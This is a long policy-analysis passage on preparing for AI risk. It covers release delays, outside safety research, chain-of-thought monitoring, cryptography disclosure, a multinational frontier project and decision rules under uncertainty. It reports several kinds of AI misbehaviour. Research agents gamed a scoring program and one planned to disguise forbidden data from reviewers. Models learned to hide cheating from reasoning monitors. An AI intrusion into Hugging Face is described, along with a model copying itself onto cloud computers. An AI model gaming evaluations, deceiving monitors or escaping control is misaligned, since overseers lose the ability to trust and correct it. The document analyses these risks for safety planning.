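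Z.ai's decision to delay releasing the weights is encouraging because the company does not belong to the British or American testing arrangements. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary delay with the continuing registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models. Two weeks is long enough to repair a few urgent flaws, but too short for foreign defenders to apply for access, test their systems and install the fixes.

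Governments could reduce this dependence by agreeing in advance to tell each other about serious flaws in widely used software, even while they restrict the models that find them. Each side would lose some opportunities for spying, but a buffer that began in one country would protect the others too.

### A model that acts on its own

Toner limits her argument to misuse by people and says she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI takeover. The buffer exists because attackers usually get a capability after its developer does, but a model that escapes control has the capability from the start. When OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the harm happened without criminals having to acquire the capability first.

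Some of the preparations would still help. Defences that help keep out a criminal also help keep out an escaped model, and stronger ones would have helped Hugging Face whoever the intruder was. The buffer may also help against open-weight models that behave badly after release. AsiaOne reports that Irregular found GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. Defenders who had used Mythos Preview to repair their systems would be better protected against such a model, even if nobody had told it to attack.

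This protection weakens as the model becomes more capable than the tools used to prepare the defences. Defenders facing an unreleased frontier model have only older models to work with, unless they trust the new one to inspect their systems. A developer therefore has to test and contain the model before using it widely, even inside the company, because the first serious failure could come before anyone outside knows the model exists.

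## Safety research that depends on access and publication

Developers learn how to test and contain their models from research, much of it done outside their own companies. For a new safety method to reach the most capable models, a researcher needs a model to study, enough compute for experiments and permission to publish, and developers elsewhere then have to adopt the method.

Each step depends on a condition that could fail. Someone has to release a suitable model or give outsiders access to one, and the people with access have to be able to afford the experiments. The researcher's employer and government must both tolerate publication. Finally, the method has to be a small enough burden on other developers that they will use it.

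### Ten failures in small open models

Researchers who can't get into a frontier company can study open-weight models instead. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents did this research. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. These included deception, invented facts and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

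For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper explaining it, and trained the model for about half an hour on one Nvidia H200 chip. A separate program scored the result and posted it where all five agents could see it.

The score combined three to five benchmarks. The program calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of the results. A method that closed 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third would have an ordinary average of 43 percent but a geometric mean of 33 percent. A method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall, so the agents couldn't ignore a difficult one. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods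 that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they hid another benchmark from the agents.

The top-scoring method for each of the ten failures beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 percent, according to Anthropic's summary of the study.

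The comparison was set up in a way that helped the agents. The human researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If random variation in scores had a standard deviation of three points, the best of 150 equally good methods would score about eight points too high. That is far too little to explain the 65-point difference on deception, but it could change the result when scores are closer.

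The work needed little compute. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, which at half an hour each would take about 800 chip-hours, or $2,400 at an assumed $3 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours on each failure, at roughly $4 an hour per agent, would add about $9,600. A university could afford this but would still depend on a company to supply the agents.

### From small models to frontier models

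The largest of the five small models has 7 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 400 times as many. A method that still works after a fivefold increase in model size may not work after a 400-fold increase.

Chen and colleagues narrowed this gap in two further experiments. In the first, teams of 12 agents worked for a week on open models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, and reduced all ten failures at the same time. In the second, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 a slightly more capable model to work on, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65 percent on simulated audits, compared with 72 percent for Anthropic's released Opus 4.8. It needed about 2,400 training examples, while some published recipes for open models use hundreds of thousands.

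This is good evidence that methods that need few resources can work near the frontier, but only Anthropic could have gathered it, because nobody else has an early copy of Claude. The audits covered only the ten failures that the agent was trying to correct. Nobody tested whether the improvements would last through the long reinforcement learning that frontier models often undergo.

Some failures may not exist in small models. A 2-billion-parameter model can't carry out a deception that takes a week of planning, so researchers can't use one to test a fix for it. Another problem, described in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), is that much alignment research has no benchmark and relies on judgment that is hard to check. If agents do that work, their results could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor other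 agents notice. A developer might then trust a model that it shouldn't.

Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had tests partly for this reason. Small open models are therefore good for studying familiar, measurable failures. To study unfamiliar failures, researchers need access to the models in which those failures first appear.

### Access by invitation

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much an invited outsider can learn. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment. However, it did not have unrestricted use of unreleased models, according to Lorica's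 *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but this estimate is quite uncertain. The main calculation gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to AI. If that share is right and the rate did double, then without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

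Readers can't fully check how METR reached its conclusion in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed most of the best evidence to avoid helping rivals. The report says that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, while METR could disclose the removal and whether the missing material mattered. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other scientists might have helped choose between these interpretations, but they can't see the evidence.

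The visit still changed what the public knew. In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its research, but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

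Reviewers who depend on a developer's invitation have a reason to go easy on it, though there is little sign that METR did so with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic gave METR access again three months later. But Anthropic was free to choose a friendlier reviewer, and a new developer could refuse all reviewers.

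Developers generally disclose much less than METR saw. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Part of the fall may be due to new questions and a different set of companies.

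### Permission to publish

Anthropic's work on cryptography shows how quickly permission to publish can shrink. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* openly described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. On November 30, the company published findings about lattices, the mathematical structures behind much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

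Five days later, Anthropic disclosed far less about weaknesses in encryption that does protect the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said both companies had promptly told the US government about the weaknesses and consulted it on what to reveal and when. They did not name any algorithm, describe their methods or give the exact dates of their discoveries.

It is sensible to treat the two cases differently, because publishing an attack on a scheme that nobody uses helps its designers, but publishing an attack on a bank's encryption could help thieves before the bank can replace it. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Waiting can also do harm, and Knodel describes about ten days of rumours that caused needless panic.

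*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration also asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause their work on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies, Google to a lesser extent, had told the National Security Agency that they were making unexpectedly fast progress. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites sources who say that all three companies complied. One source said that Anthropic had been holding back since October, well before the request became public.

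The agency is also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research in the AI industry and whether to demand to see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. Sam Altman said the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, accepts careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) that people can trust encryption only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

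The timing supports her argument, because if American developers found the weaknesses in the autumn and a Chinese developer trails by the usual seven months, it could find them by the middle of 2027 without stealing anything. The US government also wants everyone to switch to post-quantum encryption, much of which relies on lattices. A pause would leave that encryption less tested, and researchers should look for flaws in it before the switch is complete.

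The best argument for a pause is that it would leave spies with no new discoveries to steal, which matters a great deal if the companies' security is as weak as Geoffrey Irving believes. A reasonable compromise would let a few well-guarded teams continue while the companies withhold attack methods until most important systems have switched. This compromise would still shut out many academic cryptographers, who are among the people best able to find mistakes.

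### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and another model can check this text for signs of misbehaviour. This can work because a model often needs the text to work through a hard problem, so a plan to cheat may appear there before the model carries it out.

Chen and colleagues used such a monitor on their own research agents, and it flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, an agent copied the format of a benchmark into its training data. In eight, some of which also belong to the other groups, an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed proposals. One of these agents planned to disguise forbidden training data and wrote, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". A reviewer who read only the finished proposal could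 easily have missed the plan.

The 39 cases are only the ones the monitor caught. If it missed as many as it found, the true rate would be 4.9 percent instead of 2.4 percent. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. METR (2026) tested monitors on agents that secretly pursued a second task and found that accuracy depended on how strong the monitor was compared with the agent. This is a problem for anyone who has to monitor the strongest model with an older one.

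The method also relies on choices that developers make for other reasons. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. A developer could cause the same problem by accident, for example by rewarding reasoning that looks polite. Developers could also build models that reason in long lists of numbers instead of words, which may be more efficient but would prevent a monitor from reading the reasoning.

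Competition could push developers to adopt unreadable reasoning. If a company spends $10 billion a year running its models and unreadable reasoning would cut that by 30 percent, keeping the reasoning readable costs it $3 billion a year. No law requires companies to keep it readable. Even developers that prefer readable reasoning might give it up once a rival does.

Outside researchers often can't use the method on closed models even now, because the developers show customers only a summary of the reasoning. Open-weight models usually show all of it.

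### Results that a careless developer would adopt

A developer in a hurry will adopt a safety method if it is cheap, doesn't slow the model down and makes the product better. Several of the August results meet all three conditions.

| Method | Cost to the developer | Benefit to the developer | Would a hurried developer use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against invented facts | A short training run | A more reliable product | Very likely |
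| Training against instructions hidden in web pages or files | A short training run | Customers can trust its agents | Very likely |
| Training against disguised harmful requests | A short training run | Fewer scandals, but more refusals | Perhaps |
| Keeping reasoning readable | Small now, possibly large later | Easier to find faults | Only while it is cheap |
| Monitoring all use of a model | At OpenAI, a fifth as much compute as the activity itself | Early warning of accidents | Unlikely |

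A hostile developer would be more selective about which published safety research it used. A government that builds a model for cyberattacks wants it to obey orders and report honestly to its operators, so it would welcome a method that prevents deception but not training that makes the model refuse to attack. Published safety research therefore spreads best when it fixes a failure that hurts the developer as well as the public.

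Another team can put working code to use much faster than a theoretical argument, and Chen and colleagues released their code. A developer that adopts their method still has to test it on its own models, because a fix for one failure can make another worse.

Companies can also share findings directly. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes how the two companies tested each other's models in 2025. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable in simulated misuse. Each company learned about weaknesses it might have missed alone. Covering every pair of developers takes three exchanges for three developers but 190 for twenty, so publication becomes more important as the industry grows.

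### Whether publication helps rivals

Some safety research also makes models more capable. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train models on people's judgments of their behaviour, which they had developed partly as safety work. OpenAI later used the technique to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. Stopping models from cheating on tests could have a similar effect, because a coding agent that solves the real problem is worth more than one that fakes a solution.

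A further concern is that a developer could use the system that Chen and colleagues built to make models more capable. The system searches for training methods that raise benchmark scores, and the developer could replace the safety benchmarks with tests of ability. The leading companies would gain little from this because they already use AI in their research. The agents' methods were also mostly familiar, and on sycophancy, 98 percent of them used a variant of one published approach. A small developer would gain more from the code, but it would also get the safety fixes.

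Companies could reasonably publish the fixes, the training data and the tests, and be more careful with general tools that speed up all research. They could also release more measurements. METR's estimate can show rivals that AI research assistance is valuable, but not how to build it. Anthropic may be right that some of the evidence it removed would have helped rivals. But it has a commercial reason to think so, and a neutral reviewer required to explain each redaction would be more convincing.

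### When the conditions change

| What research needs | Many frontier developers | Government control | Strong open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model to study | More companies that might allow access | Officials choose who gets in | Anyone can download one |
| Compute | Little change | The state can supply or refuse it | Larger models cost more to study |
| Permission to publish | More rivals who might benefit | Officials decide | The developer can't forbid it in practice |
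| Adoption elsewhere | More developers to persuade | Other countries may never see the result | Users can remove the fix |

If there are many developers at the frontier, researchers may get access more easily, because they can ask another company when one refuses. The harder problem is then getting all the developers to adopt what the research finds. Fixes that are easy to make and improve a product would probably still spread, but models' reasoning might stop being readable.

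Government control would do the most damage to this research. Foreign researchers could lose access on the first day, and officials could classify a result before anyone else had checked it. The proposed cryptography rules would have a similar effect in one field without a government takeover. VandeHei also reports that the administration has already rejected or pulled back several unreleased models and kept this mostly secret, so outside researchers can't learn what was wrong with them.

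A secretive state can still share safety methods when it wants a rival to have them. In the 1960s, American officials spoke publicly about the electronic locks on US nuclear weapons, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to install its own. An AI project could do the same with a method for stopping models from being deceptive, if the method doesn't reveal much about how the project's model works. The rival would also need to test the method, since it has good reason to distrust anything a competitor gives it.

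Strong open-weight models help researchers most at the start. Kimi K3 is a far better stand-in for a frontier model than a model with 7 billion parameters, and no company or government can withdraw copies that researchers have already downloaded. Renting a server that can run it would cost about $86,000 for ninety days, assuming a rate of $960 a day. A well-funded university group could afford that, though retraining the model would cost much more.

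Open models can't replace access to frontier models, however, because they trail closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index. If a new kind of failure appears only above a certain level of ability, an outside researcher who finds it in an open model in August may be studying something closed models have been doing since April.

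## Hedges that protect several strategies and where they conflict

There are not nearly enough people or money to give every safety strategy its own precautions, so it makes sense to start with the hedges that protect several at once.

### If more developers reach the frontier

Chip controls, compute thresholds and any future treaty work better if governments know where the chips are. Barnett wants new AI chips to run only after their location has been verified, using a check that owners can't turn off. Chipmakers could build this check, and Washington could require it. He also wants governments to discourage direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead. Barnett expects his measures to cost relatively little today.

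If every new chip had the check and the world's AI compute grew 2.5-fold a year, chips without the check would provide 40 percent of the total after one year and 16 percent after two. That decline would help customs officers and regulators a great deal, but it would help a strict treaty less, because the older chips would still exist and the treaty could tolerate only a few thousand hidden ones.

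Governments could also share the work of building tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists evaluation standards, monitoring and safety research among the investments that gain most from international coordination. Britain's Zero Energy test network took five months to build. If five countries each built a test like it, staggered the work and shared the results, all of them would have a new test every month. Capability-based laws, company frameworks and pre-release testing would all benefit. But a test shared among five governments is more likely to leak, and a developer could then train its model to pass it.

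### If governments take control

Giving independent researchers clearance to see secret work would protect outside audits, safety research and treaty inspections. Clearing a few dozen people would cost little, but the process has to begin long before a takeover.

Allied governments could also negotiate guaranteed access to American models. If the guarantee held even under emergency export controls, it would protect pre-release testing and give foreign defenders earlier warning of new capabilities. The US government would give up some freedom to act, so an ally would need to offer something in return, such as its test results.

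A university can take a much cheaper precaution by keeping copies of the strongest open-weight models. Kimi K3's files fit on a single large hard drive. If both superpowers later stopped their developers from publishing weights, safety researchers could keep working with the copies they had, although those would slowly go out of date.

### If capable open weights spread

Better ordinary security protects against a criminal with a downloaded model, a spy with a stolen one and a model that has escaped from its developer. Software makers and the operators of hospitals, banks and power grids would do most of the work. In a paper summarised in the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski argue that spending on the basic security of critical infrastructure buys more protection per pound than training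 an advanced model.

They also wrote in August that AI was not yet finding new ways into networks with basic security in place. That is now doubtful, since GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in November without any deliberately planted weakness. But Zero Energy had no security team watching it, and most attackers will be using weaker models for some months.

Governments could also decide in advance who would respond to an emergency. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials can ask now who would notice, which agency would take charge and whether it could legally order the cloud company to shut the machines down. Answering those questions takes staff time and perhaps a new law. The plan would be useful whether the model came from a company,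 a state project or a public website, although a shutdown order to a cloud company wouldn't stop copies on private machines.

### A joint frontier project for middle powers

A much larger hedge is a frontier developer owned by countries other than the United States and China. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues set out the case for one in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (November 2025). The group includes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and several Oxford researchers.

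On one view, a mid-sized country must currently choose between dependency and weakness. If it relies on American or Chinese models, the supplier can cut it off or set the terms. If it limits its use of AI, it may fall behind economically and militarily. Open-weight models partly avoid this problem, but governments may stop developers from releasing the strongest ones. A purely national developer would be expensive and probably stay behind the frontier.

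Pooling makes economic sense because training a model costs the same however many people use it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. Countries could share the cost of training, and each could pay to run its own copies.

In October 2025, a database of known chip clusters listed 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries. It omits most of the world's chips, so only the proportions are informative. Even so, 79,000 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in ninety days. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so the other G7 countries could probably have carried out a single frontier training run if they could link the chips efficiently and take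 them from other users.

Staying at the frontier would cost far more. Abecassis and colleagues project that the price of the leading training run will grow 2.4-fold a year, from $480 million in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. The price of the leading cluster would rise from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. These are prices for one run and one cluster, and a leading company may pay for several in a year. The EU has committed more than €20 billion and plans five sites with over 100,000 AI chips each.

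*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that a serious attempt would need about $500 billion over four years and 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The five European sites would supply about a sixth of those chips. Leicht's figures are rough. They are so much higher because a developer also needs compute for experiments and for the AI agents that now do much of its research. He sets aside $65 billion for staff and $80 billion for measures such as energy subsidies, to keep voters from turning against the project. For comparison, Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* puts the expected capital spending of five American technology companies at more than $700 billion in 2026 alone.

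The partnership would have a few central facilities. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff, and might receive rights to the models in proportion to their contributions. Governments would oversee the project but leave daily decisions to its leaders, because the need for consensus has slowed earlier joint projects. The founders would choose whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish the weights. Leicht would also make members commit most of their resources irrevocably, since Washington could tempt one of them to leave by offering new data centres or an exemption from export controls.

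The plan is meant as a hedge against American pressure, but Abecassis and colleagues concede in a note that it assumes continued access to advanced chips, many of them sold by American companies. If Washington stopped the sales, Leicht suggests that members respond by threatening to withhold lithography machines and raw materials from the American chip industry. The plan would then depend on members winning a trade dispute with the United States.

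The estimate of available talent is also generous. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as having ties outside the two superpowers, but the 87 include people who were born elsewhere and now work in California.

The main safety objection is that the project would add another frontier developer. If each developer runs an independent 2 percent risk of losing control of a model, adding a fourth developer raises the chance of at least one loss of control from 5.9 to 7.8 percent. If each developer has a 90 percent chance of holding back a dangerous model, the chance that all of them do falls from 73 to 66 percent.

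Abecassis and colleagues reply that a responsible project could attract researchers who care about safety, and push other developers to compete for them by improving their practices. It would also give its members more influence over global rules. But they expect members with different interests to find it hard to keep the technology from others. That difficulty helps a country worried about being cut off, but it is a serious problem if the model is dangerous and ought to stay private.

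A founding treaty could partly answer the objection by committing members to accept inspections and to join any limit that the United States and China agree on. Without such terms, the project would increase its members' independence more than it would improve safety.

Leicht thinks a smaller version would be pointless. If Washington restricts access to the best models, a project that trails the frontier can't replace them, and if it doesn't, importing them is cheaper. This argument is persuasive for economic and military power but less so for safety research, which can use a model that is several months behind. But for now researchers can get such a model, Kimi K3, for free. A smaller project would become valuable mainly if China stopped releasing models openly.

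### The British debate

The Anthropic shutdown in June 2026 made this a practical question in London. In a July statement recorded in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science, said the episode proved that "there is actually a kill switch". Her committee wants the government to define technological sovereignty and identify the country's main dependencies. According to Pinsent Masons, the government has resisted listing the capabilities it wants to control, citing national security. Onwurah told MPs that China and Russia probably already know Britain's weaknesses, but that British companies need the information.

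Britain can host data centres without controlling them. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) estimates that Britain hosts about 4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only 0.1 percent. Foreign cloud companies manage nearly all the rest of Britain's capacity and could make the machines unusable. The researchers want British control of the computing behind critical services, and a joint frontier project with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea.

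Woodward and Rogoyski consider a British frontier model nearly impossible. They propose running existing frontier models on local machines and negotiating access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. IPPR's *Locked in*, published in November, takes an intermediate position. It recommends managing dependence on American models by pooling capabilities with other middle powers until the group becomes indispensable.

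A local copy would keep working after a cut-off, but it would no longer receive updates. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months on average, so the copy might stay ahead of them for only that long. The American developer would also have to trust Britain with its weights, and each extra site storing them is another place they could be stolen from. Open-weight models are the obvious fallback, but the United States has reportedly considered restricting its own use of Chinese ones. If it asked allies to do the same, Britain's main supply and its fallback would both depend on Washington.

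A written access guarantee is the best first step because it takes few resources and would protect Britain's AI Security Institute as well as ordinary users, though a president could still break it. Woodward and Rogoyski warn Washington that unexplained restrictions have consequences, noting that fear of losing the American GPS signal led Europe to build its own satellite navigation system, Galileo.

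### Where hedges get in each other's way

**Concentrated chip production.** Barnett wants to keep the chip supply chain concentrated, because inspectors can monitor a few factories much more easily than fifty. He would allow chipmaking equipment only into countries likely to accept future inspections. But concentration also lets a few governments cut off everyone else's chip supply, which is why other countries want their own chip industries.

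The conflict is smaller for chip design than for manufacturing. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* promises over £1.1 billion of public and private investment, and Britain's strengths are largely in design. If British companies design new chips and existing factories make them, inspectors have no additional factories to monitor. New factories outside Taiwan would protect the chip supply if war broke out there, and they wouldn't have to weaken verification if the host countries admit inspectors first. Countries that accept monitoring could get a guaranteed right to buy chips. The United States would lose some leverage, but other countries would have less reason to build unmonitored factories.

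**Secure state facilities.** Moving frontier research into a guarded government site would make model weights harder to steal, but it would exclude most of the people who check safety claims and make a treaty harder to verify. Barnett notes that states may refuse to let inspectors into classified research programmes, and that this problem arises even if there is no secret programme, because rivals need to confirm that none exists.

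Governments can guard model weights without classifying everything related to them. A company could keep its models in a data centre with military-grade security while outsiders with security clearances test them there and publish a summary. Barnett suggests resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. Governments should reserve full secrecy for findings that would directly help an attacker, such as a method for breaking encryption now in use. Officials who also want to classify safety results should have to explain why.

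**Open weights.** Publishing a model helps independent researchers but shortens the adaptation buffer. A middle-power project could shorten it further. Arab News' *Public AI is the new multilateralism* describes an "Airbus for AI" that would make its base models freely available. Base models haven't had the training that usually teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

A developer could share the weights with selected laboratories first and publish them later, but only if the group is small. If each laboratory has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the weights in any month, the chance of a leak within six months is 11 percent with 20 laboratories and 70 percent with 200. A larger group could use and retrain the model on the developer's servers. Immediate publication is better for a model that adds little danger beyond that of models people can already download, because secrecy would greatly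 hinder researchers while giving defenders almost no benefit.

### Choosing when people dispute the odds

Experts disagree widely about which of these futures is likely, and how a planner handles that disagreement can affect which plan they choose. The scores in this table are invented, and higher is better.

| Plan (invented scores) | Few developers | Government control | Open weights spread |
|---|---|---|---|
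| Put everything into a company agreement | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Seek a smaller agreement and buy hedges | 70 | 50 | 50 |

To maximise expected value, planners multiply each plan's score in each future by the probability of that future and add the results. With a 60 percent chance of few developers and a 20 percent chance of each of the other two futures, the concentrated plan scores 66 and the hedged plan 62. The hedged plan scores higher if the chance of few developers falls below about 54 percent and the other two futures remain equally likely.

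Minimising the greatest regret requires no probabilities. Regret is the difference between a plan's score and the best available score in the same future. The concentrated plan's greatest regret is 50, if open weights spread, and the hedged plan's is 30, if there are few developers, so this rule chooses the hedged plan. A weakness of the rule is that its choice can depend on a plan nobody adopts. If a reckless third plan is added that scores 130 with few developers and −10 otherwise, the hedged plan's greatest regret rises to 60. The rule then chooses the concentrated plan, although the scores of the two original plans have not changed.

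Planners could also choose the plan with the best worst case, which is again the hedged one. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, describes this rule as often too conservative. Planners who followed it would give up any gain in the likely futures to avoid a slightly worse result in the least likely one.

Robust decision making instead identifies the simulated futures in which each plan fails. If 40 is an acceptable score, the hedged plan passes in all three futures and the concentrated plan passes in only one. The simulations might also show that the concentrated plan fails whenever an outside developer is less than three months behind. Planners could then keep that plan while the gap is wide and monitor whether it narrows. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies the method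 to climate policy, comparing strategies across many economic models without assigning each model a probability of being right.

The method still depends on which futures the analysts include. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism, which skewed the list. They try to avoid this by varying three features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, for each of four kinds of threat, which gives eight scenarios per kind.

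In their pilot, most decision rules produced nearly the same ranking of government capabilities, with mobilising institutions and joint international action near the top. The exception was a rule that counted only actions able to decide the outcome of a crisis, under which mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios and containing a deployed model in 32 percent. The team had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so the rankings are only illustrative. If a fuller study produced similar results, governments could start on the common priorities without first agreeing on a method.

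It makes sense to calculate the break-even probability before arguing about forecasts. In the invented example, two people who put the chance of few developers at 60 and 90 percent would choose the same plan, because both estimates are above the break-even probability of 54 percent. They would need a more careful method only if their estimates fell on opposite sides of 54 percent, or if one outcome were too terrible to average with the others.

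### One likely future or several

No single organisation has to prepare for every future if several divide the work. One group could work on an agreement between companies, another on treaty inspections and a third on defences against open-weight models. Each would develop expertise, and the field would have something ready in most futures.

The argument for concentrating on the most likely future is that some work achieves nothing below a certain size. Time may also be short, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that many preparations may not be ready in time if the fastest forecasts are right.

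Suppose a field has 90 researchers who could prepare for either of two futures, one with a 60 percent chance of happening and the other with a 25 percent chance. In either future, the work has a 40 percent chance of success if 30 people prepared for it, 60 percent if 60 did and 70 percent if all 90 did. Putting everyone on the likelier future gives an overall chance of 42 percent, while putting 60 on it and 30 on the other gives 46 percent. But if 30 people would have only a 10 percent chance, the split gives 38.5 percent, and putting everyone on the likelier future is better. Splitting therefore works better when each extra person adds less than the one before, which is probably true of research on monitoring models. It works worse for a joint frontier project, because a tenth of Leicht's budget would buy less than a tenth of the result.

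A good portfolio of strategies has to be planned, because if each organisation separately prepares for the most likely future, nobody prepares for the others. Funders are best placed to notice the gaps, and to notice when they are paying one group to keep chip production concentrated and another to spread it out.

### When to change the plan

A signpost is useful only if planners have already decided what to do when they reach it. These thresholds are judgments, and planners should revise them when they have better data.

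| Signpost | Position in December 2026 | Change of plan |
|---|---|---|
| An outside developer comes within three months of the leading companies | Kimi K3 was about five months behind in July | Bring it into agreements, and rely more on safeguards that work alone |
| Most of a leading developer's models fall below a legal compute threshold | Already true of Anthropic in California | Add capability tests to the law |
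| Open-weight models come within three months of the frontier in hacking | Six to seven months behind in October | Seek longer release delays and start defences before the capability appears |
| Huawei makes over 10 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia | Under 4 percent | Stop counting on chip controls to preserve a lead |
| One country has several thousand untracked H100-equivalents | Probably true of China | Find the chips before setting a low treaty ceiling |
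| Washington moves frontier training into classified facilities | No sign of this | Send in cleared reviewers and shift outside research to open models |
| Allied testers miss two frontier releases in a row | Britain missed one in September | Invoke access guarantees |
| Washington and Beijing exchange data centre locations | They have agreed only on a channel for incidents | Put more effort into treaty inspections |

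The world has probably already passed two of these signposts, the ones for legal thresholds and untracked chips. Legislators can respond to the first fairly easily, but finding hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips is much harder.

Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a signpost's credibility, while missed ones let harm build up. He adds that without continuous funding, indicators decay into occasional check-ins that give no warning. Waiting for a second reading can reduce false alarms. If a quarterly measurement has a 20 percent chance of a false alarm, two independent ones have a 4 percent chance of both being false alarms. But waiting takes three months, which could be most of the time available for repairing software. Planners could take small, reversible steps after the first reading, such as opening talks or warning network owners, and save larger ones for after the second.
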